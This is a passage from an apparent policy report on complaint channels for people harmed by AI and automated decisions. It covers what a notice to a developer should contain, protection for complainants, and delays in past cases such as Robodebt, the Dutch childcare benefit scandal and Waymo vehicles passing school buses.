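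The ombudsman and the FCA can produce joint thematic reviews without waiting for the bill, although the government plans to make regular reports of this kind compulsory. The reviews will describe the complaints they see and how the ombudsman resolves them, so that firms can settle similar cases themselves. The law firm TLT expected the first review later in the year (*FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process*, August 2026). A similar review of AI complaints would be too slow to stop a faulty software update, but it could show landlords which checks an ombudsman expects them to make before relying on a criminal record.

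### A daily feed of phone numbers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares complaints about unwanted calls without investigating them individually. Someone who gets an automated sales call can report the number that appeared on their phone, when the call came, what it was about and whether the voice was a recording. Since August 2017 the FTC has released these details every working day, without the complainant's name. Phone companies and the makers of call-blocking apps combine them with their own data to decide which numbers to block or label as probable spam. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, also publishes data from the complaints it receives.

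The people who report these calls are not the caller's customers, and the caller doesn't want to hear from them. The feed instead goes to companies that can block the calls without the caller's cooperation.

Some evidence suggests that such lists work. In 2018, Sharbani Pandit and colleagues tested blocklists built from several sources, including complaints to the FTC. The lists could stop more than 55% of later unwanted calls, and wrongly included only 0.01% of the legitimate business numbers the researchers checked. However, the test does not show how many fewer calls people received because of the feed. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell from about 5 million in the 2021 financial year to about 2 million in 2024, but phone companies also had to start verifying caller identities in 2021. Callers can get around a list by displaying a false number, which may belong to someone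 innocent.

A similar feed might work for sexual deepfakes. A channel could send app stores, web hosts and payment companies the addresses of tools that people say produced nude images of them. Someone should check each address first, because wrongly cutting off an ordinary photo editor could ruin a business, while wrongly blocking a phone number is usually a nuisance. A daily feed would help rejected tenants much less. A phone company can block a number as soon as it has one, but nobody can tell from a screening tool's name what is wrong with it.

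### What AI complaint portals pass on

The EU's AI Office passes a complaint to another authority only if the complainant has agreed. This rule is sensible for complaints that name the person, but the Office could still tell a national authority that six people have complained about the same hiring tool, if the message contains nothing that identifies them. The complaint form could explain that people are choosing only whether the Office may forward their complaint, and that it will be counted either way.

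California is more secretive and exempts its reports on critical safety incidents from public records law. According to CalMatters, state legislators and the governor will receive the reports' contents, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the yearly summary due from 2027 will not identify the models involved. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report might explain how to steal a model or get around its safeguards. But a company that uses one of those models could read the summary without learning that it concerns its own supplier.

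### Complaints that may never reach the developer

Public bodies that buy software can fail to pass complaints on to the company able to fix the fault. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) looked for weaknesses of this kind in an unnamed Dutch municipality. The study covered Avola, a tool that caseworkers use to decide whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, so, like CrimSAFE, it is at most a simple form of AI.

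The municipality describes Avola in its public algorithm register. The researchers wanted to know whether outsiders could work out from the register how the system operates and who oversees it. They recruited four municipal employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations. They first interviewed the municipal employees and used the register and internal documents to draw a map of the system. The other four participants then discussed what they expected from the register. In two three-hour workshops, six of the eight participants corrected and extended the map.

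The researchers used a method from safety engineering to find ways the arrangement could fail. The method starts with a loss to prevent, such as someone being wrongly denied benefits. It then traces who controls what, what information they get back, and what would happen if someone failed to act.

The municipality sends each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. According to an internal assessment of Avola, nobody tracked error rates because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Avola's developer, Bizzomate, receives incident reports, but the participants could not tell whether these covered people's cases or were only technical logs. De Troya and colleagues concluded that caseworkers might handle complaints one at a time, so nobody would notice a repeated error or ask Bizzomate to correct it.

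The researchers inferred this possibility from documents and interviews and did not observe it. They also did not interview Bizzomate, which may have tests or reports that the municipality never mentioned. Still, a complaint about a faulty rule shouldn't end with the caseworker who applied it, because a caseworker who corrects one decision has no reason to think the rule will fail for the next applicant.

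The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map. One of them explained that their work was more about "the human interest" than about systems. That is a good way to treat complainants, but a developer also needs to know which part of the software to examine.

### What a notice to a developer should contain

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the fault, and needs to know how much of it anyone has confirmed. A notice about the screening tool from the earlier example, whose complaints rose from two a month to ten after an update, might look like this:

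| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | The tenant-screening tool, in the version released on 2 March |
| Suspected fault | Reports include another person's criminal record |
| Number of complaints | Ten people, after linking duplicates; the usual number is two a month |
| Dates of the refusals | 4 to 27 March |
| Checked so far | Court records confirm the mistake in three cases; nobody has examined the other seven |
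| Harm | Eight people lost a flat and two are waiting for a decision |
| Possible lead | Nine of the ten have common surnames |
| Request | Compare the old and new versions, find others affected, and say whether to suspend the update |

The dates in the notice let the developer check whether the update came before the problem. The statement of what the channel has checked keeps readers from mistaking a cluster of complaints for proof, and lets the channel send the notice before investigators have opened every file. The lead may be wrong, but the developer can test it with little effort.

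The details to pass on depend on the harm. For a false search summary, the developer needs the exact wording of the search, the date, the language and a copy of the summary. For a crash, the company needs the time and place to find its sensor data. A notice about a deepfake should name the tool and describe what it produced, but not include the image. If the person shown is a child, sending a copy could itself be a crime.

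### Who does what, and by when

The channel should send the notice to the deployer and the developer at the same time. If it wrote to the landlord first and waited, the landlord and the screening company could each say the other was responsible, as they did in Arroyo's case.

The landlord can save its settings, tell staff to check disputed records by hand, and reconsider the applicants it turned away. Only the developer can find out why the software attached the wrong record and whether other landlords' applicants have the same problem. If the developer finds a fault, it should tell all of those landlords, because any it leaves out will keep relying on old reports.

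From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require deployers of the high-risk systems it lists to tell the developer about serious incidents. This helps only if the deployer notices the incident. *AFCA releases latest systemic issues insights*, Jacobson's summary of AFCA's report on the second half of 2025, describes the risk when financial firms treat a system's output as final or can't see how well an outsourced process works. A landlord with a dozen flats is probably even less able to see how well a system works.

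Many products also involve a third company, which built the underlying model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, widen the existing gaps between what the model's developer, the product's developer and the deployer know. The product's developer should therefore have to forward the notice to the model's developer if it suspects the model is at fault, and tell the channel that it has done so. Otherwise it could say it had referred the problem to its supplier and report nothing further.

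A reasonable deadline for a full reply is 15 days. The CFPB gives companies 15 days to answer an individual complaint, and California gives developers the same time to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury. In the screening example, the faulty update wrongly rejects an extra 400 people a month, so it would wrongly reject about 200 more people during a 15-day wait. So the developer should say within two working days who is handling the notice and whether it will restore the old version in the meantime. A tool producing sexual images of children needs a response within hours.

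In its reply, the developer should state whether it reproduced the fault, when the fault began, how many people it affected and what has changed. If the developer finds nothing wrong, it should describe what it tested. The channel can then ask for a few recent cases or check whether the complaints stop. If complaints about new refusals keep arriving at ten a month after the developer makes a change, the repair has probably failed.

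Someone also has to make sure that the company reads what it receives. AFCA investigated a firm that had left 2,315 logs from credit bureaus untouched over several years. The logs showed errors in the bureaus' records of debts owed by the firm's customers, and some customers' credit files still listed debts that no longer existed. After AFCA stepped in, the firm cleared the logs, introduced quarterly audits and invited the affected customers to have their losses assessed. By February 2025, 92 had asked for this, and the firm had offered 58 of them a little over A$70,000 in total. The low number of requests suggests that a developer should work out who lost something wherever it can, rather than rely on people to answer a letter about an error they may never have known about.

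The regulator should get a copy of the notice on the first day. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator already has the dates and evidence and does not have to start from a new complaint. As in Australia, the channel should keep pressing for a repair unless the regulator is already seeking one. Otherwise, each body could assume the other was dealing with it.

### Protecting the person who complained

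Removing names may not be enough to hide who complained. A landlord who turned down three people in March could easily guess which of them wrote to an ombudsman. A notice that mentioned an applicant with a court-appointed conservator would have identified Mikhail Arroyo to both companies.

Much of the investigation can happen without identifying anyone. A screening company can search all its recent reports for matches based only on a name, and the complainants' reports should turn up among the rest. If that fails, the channel can ask some complainants for permission to share their reference numbers. It should ask separately for permission to tell the landlord, to tell the developer and to publish an example, because a tenant may be happy for a software company to see her file but afraid of how her landlord will react.

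A single complainant's circumstances may be so unusual that any useful notice would identify her. The channel should tell her so and normally let her decide whether to send it. An exception might be reasonable if other people face serious physical danger, as they might from a car that fails to detect wheelchairs. Even then, the channel should warn her before sending anything.

Confidentiality can also mean that the channel tells complainants nothing about its dealings with the company. This may be reasonable while the facts are in dispute. Afterwards, a short message saying that a complaint had helped to find a fault would take little effort and might encourage the person to report any others.

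### Will companies withhold data if findings are published?

Companies are likely to object that they will be less open if the channel publishes its findings. A developer that expects to see its reply in a newspaper will have a lawyer write it, and may admit only what the channel can already prove. The many medical device reports that gave "insufficient information" as the problem lend some support to this objection, though the manufacturers may not have known what the problem was. Early publication could also damage a company whose product later turns out to be sound.

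Secrecy has disadvantages for other people, however. The seventh AFCA report describes cases without naming the firms, so other firms can learn from the mistakes but customers can't tell whether they were affected. Libatique (2026) reports in *Renewals and rejected claims put brokers in AFCA's frame* that the ninth edition covers motor insurance claims that insurers declined on grounds that were too narrow. If that edition also omits the names, drivers whose claims failed won't know whether to ask for a review. Non-users need the names even more, because they may never have heard of the company involved.

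Some companies keep answering complaints even when their names are public. The CFPB has named companies in its public complaint database since 2012, and they still answer almost all complaints on time, although these answers can contain very little information.

The better response is to require developers to provide their update history, the number of people screened and their test results, with a penalty for leaving any of these out. The channel would then depend on goodwill mainly for information that is hard to demand, such as an engineer's guess about the cause. It could keep those parts of the reply confidential, and the law could give some credit to companies that report a fault before anyone complains.

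Delaying publication can meet much of the remaining concern. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the company 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. An AI channel could likewise share a notice only with the companies and the regulator until the developer has repaired the fault or 90 days have passed. It would then publish the name of the system, the fault, the dates and the repair, but nothing that identified a complainant or showed people how to misuse the system. Where people can protect themselves, for example by asking a landlord to check a criminal record, the channel should warn them as soon as it confirms the fault. If the developer never replied, the channel should publish that too.

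## How early complaints revealed past failures

A complaint channel can give early warning only if people complain, and someone acts, before the harm spreads. Five past cases show how this can fail: the collapse of a British investment firm, neglect at an English hospital, two government schemes that wrongly demanded money from families and welfare recipients, and driverless taxis that drove past stopped school buses. In the first four, complaints or warnings began at least two years before anyone in charge dealt with the main fault.

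The detection delay is hard to measure exactly because harm often begins before anyone records it, and an organisation may know about a fault long before admitting it. Each delay below runs from the earliest reliably dated harm or warning to the point when a body with the power to act dealt with the main fault. Smaller improvements, such as a clearer letter, do not count as the end of the delay.

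### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold "mini-bonds", through which members of the public lend money to a company at a promised rate of interest. According to the LCF Independent Investigation, it had raised £237 million from 11,625 people by December 2018, or about £20,000 each. The FCA had authorised the firm, which made it look safe. But LCF did not need the FCA's permission to issue such bonds, and its business plan showed no revenue from regulated business in 2015 or 2016.

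Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, investigated the FCA's conduct and found serious failures (Gloster, 2020). FX News Group's *FCA under fire for failures of LCF regulation* reports that one person called the FCA at least 15 times between 15 July 2016 and 22 February 2018 with detailed concerns about LCF. The FCA did not respond properly to these or other allegations of possible fraud. It ordered LCF to withdraw its marketing in December 2018, and the firm entered administration on 30 January 2019, according to the FCA. The order came 29 months after the first of these calls, and people had been buying the bonds before then.

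Fifteen calls from one person are hard to weigh as evidence, because a scheme that counts complainants would record only one, and a persistent caller can be wrong. But the FCA had also intervened six times over misleading LCF promotions, according to New City Agenda's *London Capital & Finance*, and had kept all six interventions confidential. The team responsible treated each breach separately and did not ask whether together they pointed to a problem with the firm. Both the calls and the breaches were known within the FCA, which had the power to act, but nobody connected them.

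It is less clear how much money a faster response would have saved. Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report* quotes the investigation's view that it was "at the least, possible" that better regulation would have kept LCF from taking in so much. Earlier action would mainly have protected people who had not yet invested.

### Stafford Hospital

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital received appalling care. Relatives described unwashed patients, and food and water left out of reach. Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired two inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital. The second heard more than 250 witnesses. In *Press Statement*, Francis blamed the suffering of hundreds of people on a system that "ignored the warning signs".

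The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust wrote quarterly reports on complaints, and the first inquiry into the trust included an analysis of those from 2005 to 2009. But a quarterly total shows little about what happened on a ward. "Twelve complaints about nursing" could mean that twelve people waited too long for a pillow or that they went without water. One of Francis's 290 recommendations called for regulators to pay more attention to the accounts people give in their complaints, as well as to the numbers.

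Until 2009, the Healthcare Commission, which then regulated hospitals in England, both inspected wards and reviewed complaints that hospitals had failed to settle. It seemed well placed to notice problems, but Francis found that it could not afford a proper complaints unit, according to The Independent's *The Francis report*. The regional health authority did not help either, because it saw its role as defending the trust against the Commission.

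The Commission opened an investigation in March 2008, mainly because the hospital's death rate among emergency patients looked high. A local campaign led by Julie Bailey, whose mother had died there, added to the pressure. The Commission published a highly critical report in March 2009. Measured from January 2005, the delay was 38 months to the investigation and 50 months to the report. That date is only the start of the period the inquiry covered, so the first patient may have been neglected earlier.

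Relatives had noticed the neglect and complained, and the trust had accepted and counted their complaints, but nobody with authority read them as a whole. Death rates eventually prompted the investigation, but they are a poor substitute for complaints because they don't include patients who go thirsty and survive.

### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, working parents can receive a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. In 2012 and 2013 the tax authority received tips about possible fraud involving childminders. It visited 20 childminders who worked through one agency and later inspected the agency's books. Neither inspection established whether any particular family was entitled to the money. In July 2014 the authority nevertheless decided to stop the benefit from 1 September for all roughly 232 families who used the agency, and to check their cases individually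 afterwards.

In the wider scandal, the authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to examine more closely, but people picked out these 232 families because they used the same agency. Even so, the families were in much the same position as a tenant rejected by a screening tool, because they had to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence.

According to *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, a report by the Dutch National Ombudsman's investigators (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), the authority asked parents for documents. If it found them inadequate, it did not say which were missing or wrong, and it never let anyone send more. Parents then had to object to an unexplained decision. The authority missed the legal deadline for 41% of their 390 objections, by 18 months on average. Meanwhile it demanded back the benefit for the first eight months of 2014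 and, in many cases, for earlier years.

The agency's director began complaining to the tax authority in October 2014 but did not receive the inspection report on his own books until December 2016. The Ombudsman became involved in February 2016, when a lawyer complained about seven overdue objections she had filed for three clients. She also pointed out that the authority had stopped the benefit for every family using the agency. Because this showed that the problem went beyond her clients, the Ombudsman investigated how the whole group had been treated.

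In his report of 9 August 2017, 35 months after the payments stopped, he found that the authority had been disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had reached a similar conclusion in an internal memo that March, but the memo did not become public until 2020.

Little changed after the National Ombudsman's report on childminding. *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017), an internal note from the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën), discussed the possible legal consequences of an apology. A later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, confirmed that the report had not led to any internal inquiry into the operation. Nextens reported that the Ombudsman repeated his recommendation after the country's highest administrative court ruled in one family's case. In a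 debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the MP Pieter Omtzigt said that the grounds for stopping the benefit had turned out to be wrong, because the problems behind the tips had been resolved in 2013.

In November 2019 an advisory committee found institutional bias in the authority's treatment of these families, and the government agreed to compensate them. That was 62 months after the payments stopped and 27 months after the Ombudsman's report. By the time the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, it involved tens of thousands of families. The Ombudsman had reached the right conclusion about the complaint, but he could only make recommendations, and the authority he had criticised was responsible for carrying them out.

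### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian system for recovering welfare overpayments known as Robodebt used a simple averaging rule and no machine learning. It is still relevant to AI because what happens to a complaint depends little on how sophisticated the software is. If an ombudsman can miss the main fault in a rule that fits in one sentence, a fault inside a neural network is unlikely to be easier to find.

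Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain. If the person did not respond or left gaps, the system filled in the missing fortnights with an average of the income in the tax record. Suppose a casual worker is employed all year but works in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and claims benefits in the other 13. The tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

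People on benefits had Centrelink accounts and were supposed to enter their earnings online, so strictly speaking they were users. But the rule could produce a debt for someone who had never opened the letter.

Staff began applying the new approach by hand in July 2015, and the fully automated version followed in September 2016. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17, up from roughly 20,000 a year. It also stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had held years earlier.

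The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, started investigating Centrelink's automated debt system in January 2017 and published a report on 10 April (*Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*, 2017). That is fast for an official inquiry, and it began with few complaints. The Ombudsman told the Parliament of Australia that the office received 331 complaints about the system from November 2016 to March 2017. The system sent debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016 alone, so about one person in 400 complained to the Ombudsman, though this comparison is rough because the periods differ and many people complained only to Centrelink.

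*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) found many problems with how the system treated people. Letters left out the helpline number, staff could not explain the debts, and the system automatically added a 10% recovery fee in some cases. The department improved the letters and stopped automatically charging the fee to people who responded.

However, the report was reassuring about the main fault, calling the debts accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. But if a casual worker could not find old payslips, the average was all the department had, and a false debt could count as accurate. The report noted that averaging overstated some debts and recommended explaining this better to the people affected, but it did not conclude that the department should stop averaging.

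A month before the report, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, had correctly decided in one person's case that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the hundreds of thousands of others affected had no way of hearing about it.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow this use of averages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position during its investigation. It also criticised the departments' influence over the wording of the Ombudsman's report, which the government then cited to defend the system.

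In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the eight recommendations from 2017. Seven months later the government stopped raising debts from income averages alone and conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. Staff had begun using the new approach 52 months earlier. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people.

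A wrong or incomplete finding can do more damage than a long wait, because critics then have to argue against the complaint body as well as the agency. An AI ombudsman could make such a finding if it checked whether a tenant-screening tool had followed its settings but not whether those settings were lawful.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stop for such buses in Austin and Atlanta. The children were bystanders, and the most effective complainant was the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), which runs the city's public schools.

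Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo vehicles illegally passing the stop arm 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. An incident in Atlanta on 22 September, rather than this footage, prompted the federal inquiry. The US road-safety regulator (NHTSA) opened the inquiry on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which lists one media report about Atlanta and no complaints from the public.

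The regulator acted without waiting for more reports because it reasoned that Waymo's cars, which were driving about two million miles a week, had probably been in similar incidents already. News of the Atlanta case then prompted Austin ISD to look through its own recordings. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, an assistant chief of its police says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

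Waymo gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and says its own monitoring found it. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, the company decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. Every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November.

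On 20 November, Austin ISD complained to Waymo's lawyers that five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove on. These five violations do not prove that the fix failed, because they happened before it reached the whole fleet. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and four each afternoon on school days. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

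On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office cited the letter in an e-mail to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) and asked whether the company had paused, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on a recall eight days later and filed it on 10 December. The recall changed nothing in the 3,067 vehicles it covered, because they all had the new software already, but it put the fault and the promised repair on public record, where others could check them.

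### Did the repair work?

The update did not stop the violations. Austin ISD had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The rate fell from 19 in three months to five in two months, but those two months included the winter holiday, and the numbers are too small to credit the update with the difference.

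One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars in uncertain situations, whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, records that the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus. Five cars that were not Waymo's also passed it, which supports Waymo's view that its record should be compared with that of human drivers but doesn't excuse the assistant's answer. Software that stopped cars from taking into account whether they were blocking a bus could not have prevented this mistake.

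There are signs of other causes too. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and the software release that Waymo blamed came out in late August. If any of the nine happened before then, something else was also wrong. The filing linked only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The period after the fix was also longer, so the fix may still have reduced how often incidents happened.

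Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That would be encouraging if it holds. However, schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation depends on a camera and someone to check the footage. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot work out whether the rate fell. As of December 2026, the inquiry had not reached a conclusion.

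### The five delays compared

| | London Capital & Finance | Stafford Hospital | Dutch childcare benefit | Robodebt | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | Before July 2016 | 2005 or earlier | September 2014 | July 2015 | May 2025 in Atlanta; September 2025 for the recalled fault |
| First complaints or warnings | By July 2016 | In the trust's reports from 2005 | October 2014 | By late 2016 | By mid-October 2025 |
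| First official finding | FCA acted in December 2018 | March 2009 | August 2017 | April 2017, but missed the main fault | None yet; Waymo found one cause in October 2025 |
| First repair | Marketing withdrawn, December 2018 | After the investigation opened in 2008 | Compensation agreed, late 2019 | Clearer letters, early 2017 | Software update, November 2025 |
| End of harm | Sales stopped; investors' losses remained | No clear date | No clear date | New debts from averages alone stopped in November 2019 | Not established |
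| Detection delay | At least 29 months | 38 to 50 months | 62 months | 52 months | Under six weeks for the recalled fault; the other causes are still under inquiry |
| Where the chain broke | Nobody grouped the warnings | Nobody in authority read the complaints together | The authority did not act on the finding | The investigation missed the main fault | Nobody checked the footage at first; the repair was incomplete |

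The Dutch figure would be 30 months if it ended with Palmen's memo. Robodebt's would be close to zero if it ended with the 2014 legal warning, which came before the scheme began. In both cases, people inside the government recognised the problem well before the government stopped defending its actions. More complaints would have told those insiders little they didn't already know, though they might have made the problem harder to ignore.

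### Why some complaints worked faster

Complaints probably work fastest against mistakes that the organisation also regards as mistakes. Waymo had little reason to want its cars to pass school buses, and once engineers understood the fault, repairing it took some work and caused the company some embarrassment. Robodebt, by contrast, was cheap to run because of its averaging rule, and admitting that the rule was unlawful meant repaying a very large sum. In the Dutch case, the families were complaining about the authority's own decision to be tough on fraud.

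The same distinction matters for Carmen Arroyo's complaint. CoreLogic had good reason to correct an out-of-date record, but a landlord that chose to reject anyone with a pending charge could ignore complaints about that policy unless an outside body could overrule it.

Camera footage helped the school district in Austin because it didn't have to rely on a bus driver's word against a company's. The recordings were dated, so the district could also separate violations before Waymo's assurance from those after it. But nobody looked for Waymo cars in the footage until a news story from another state prompted the search. The Dutch parents had to produce the evidence themselves without knowing what was missing, and the Australian welfare recipients had to get it from employers they had left years before. A rejected tenant's position is more like theirs than the school district's.

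An organised complainant can see a pattern that individuals can't. A child who saw one taxi pass a bus might have thought little of it, but the district could report 19 cases, an average of 1.5 a week, and had a lawyer to write the letter. The Dutch childminding agency was also organised, and its director complained within weeks of the payments stopping, but the complaint failed because the tax authority suspected the agency. A landlords' association or a software company might dismiss a tenants' union in a similar way, so an independent body needs to examine the evidence before the accused organisation judges who is credible.

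NHTSA's questions were hard to ignore because of its power over recalls. It is unclear how much this sped up the repair, because Waymo had finished installing the fix a week before the e-mail about Austin. The FCA also had strong powers but did not use them against LCF for more than two years. The difference may lie in how the two regulators treated a first report. NHTSA assumed that one filmed incident meant there were others, while the FCA treated each breach as isolated.

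A news report, rather than a complaint, started the inquiry into the Waymo fault, and the company says its own monitoring led to the fix. The district's records were most useful afterwards, when they gave the regulator a reason to ask about a recall and showed that violations continued. A developer with good monitoring may often know about a fault before anyone complains, but outsiders still need a way to tell whether the repair worked.

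### The failures nobody remembers

Four of these cases are famous because warnings failed. Suppose complaints reveal 100 serious faults in a year, and organisations quietly repair 90 of them within a month. The other ten drag on, and some lead to public inquiries. Anyone who studied only the inquiries would conclude that complaints hardly ever work, even though 90% worked in this example. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, and five well-known cases aren't enough to estimate it.

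The fifteen calls about LCF are easier to recognise as a warning now that the firm has collapsed. The FCA also receives alarming calls about firms that turn out to be sound, and no inquiry investigates those. Judging how badly the FCA misread the LCF calls would require knowing how many other firms had a similarly detailed and persistent critic, and what happened to those firms.

Some successes leave a record. In 2015 the Dutch tax authority made 3,745 families wait three to six months for a child-related benefit while it looked into possible irregularities. That was 16 times as many families as in the childminding case. The National Ombudsman investigated this too, and the authority accepted that the delay was disproportionate and should not have happened, and changed its policy. Van den Berg and colleagues' report covers the episode in a few lines of its foreword. Hardly anyone outside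 the Netherlands has heard of it, presumably because the payments resumed and the authority admitted its mistake.

Even this success was limited, because the families had already waited for months. The complaint process did more to prevent a repeat than to prevent the original harm. The lesson also did not spread far, since the same authority did not clear its overdue objections from the childminding agency's families until mid-2017. The case of the Australian lender that sent 228 wrong refusal letters was another quiet success, but it too came to light after some customers had gone two years without the help they requested.

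A fairer test would include all the investigations a body opens, even those that end without a scandal. NHTSA records what prompted each inquiry and how many complaints it had received by then. Researchers could use every defect inquiry over ten years to compare how long faults had existed when complaints prompted the inquiry with how long they had existed when news reports or companies' own data did. This would still miss faults that nobody investigated, which only random checks of decisions that nobody had complained about could reveal.

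## Deciding who should run the channel

Whoever runs a complaint channel for non-users needs to connect related complaints and have the power to act on them. The FCA had the power to stop London Capital & Finance but did not connect the warnings about it, while the Dutch National Ombudsman connected the complaints about childcare benefit but could only recommend a remedy. A government could extend the remit of its existing ombudsmen, give one scheme authority over several industries, create an ombudsman for AI, or set up a body that collects incident reports from the public.

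### Extending existing ombudsmen

A housing ombudsman already knows how landlords choose tenants, how quickly flats are let and what a careful landlord would check. An ombudsman usually has power only over its own sector, though, so it could question the landlord about a refusal but not the company that built the screening tool.

Ireland's Ombudsman for Children examines complaints about public bodies, schools and some hospitals, so a girl whose classmates passed around a deepfake of her could complain about how her school responded, but not about the maker of the image tool. The EU's AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights new powers to obtain documents about high-risk AI. In its *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Ombudsman's office asked for Irish law to guarantee these bodies extra resources, which they will need if nobody on their staff can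 interpret the documents.

In Australia, the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman (TIO) wants to handle complaints about digital platforms as well as phone companies. It first offered to do so in February 2023, according to Technology Decisions' *TIO aims to lead service for digital platform complaints* (2023). AAP's *Aussie social media ban complaints lost in digital void* reports that the competition regulator and a review of the country's online safety law have both recommended an ombudsman for platforms. But in a joint statement in May 2026, four regulators backed minimum standards for platforms' own complaint handling and promised only to study the gaps in outside schemes (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum issued joint statement on internal dispute resolution standards* (2026)).

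The TIO's main evidence is the 1,537 complaints about platforms that it received from January 2023 to August 2025 but had no power to resolve. According to Information Age's *Where can you complain when big tech ignores you*, 36% were about access to accounts, 34% about fees and charges, and 25% about faulty products and services. Five companies, including Google and Meta, accounted for 71% of the complaints.

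These complaints come mostly from users. Someone shown in a deepfake has no account to be locked out of and no bill to dispute, so the figures are a poor guide to how many non-users would complain. The numbers are also small. The TIO received 719 platform complaints in 2025, according to ChannelNews' *Mobile And Internet Reliability Complaints Surge In Q2*. It received 53,834 about phones and the internet in the year to June 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26*, or about 75 for every platform complaint. The number of platform complaints may be low partly because few people complain to an office that they know can't help.

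The TIO also commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 people. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Someone to turn to* found that four in five had at least one problem with a digital service in the past year. CommBank's *Online disputes cost Australians almost $500m* (2026) reports that only three in five complained and that many were unsure where to find help. Wilding (2026), an academic who supports the TIO's bid, notes that 67% of those who complained to a service were dissatisfied with the outcome. Non-users probably complain even less often, because many can't name the company responsible.

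The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman (TIO) argues that the new role should include powers to investigate systemic issues, require remedies and make binding decisions. Non-users would need the role to have all of these powers, plus a rule that allows them to complain. The TIO has some experience with such rules, since it already takes complaints from people whose land a phone company enters.

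### One scheme for several industries

Under a more ambitious scheme, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) will hear scam complaints about banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms from 31 March 2027. These companies have had to be AFCA members since 1 September 2026. AFCA calls the scheme the first of its kind in the world.

Suppose a scammer advertises a fake investment on a social media site, sends the victim text messages and receives the money in a bank account. If each industry had its own ombudsman, the victim would have to complain three times, about the site, the phone company and the bank. *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mallesons, explains that under the draft rules AFCA could add any of the three companies to a complaint at any stage, even if the victim had not named it. AFCA could also ask for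 help from a member outside the dispute. A similar power would have let an ombudsman question both WinnResidential and CoreLogic even if Carmen Arroyo had complained about only one of them.

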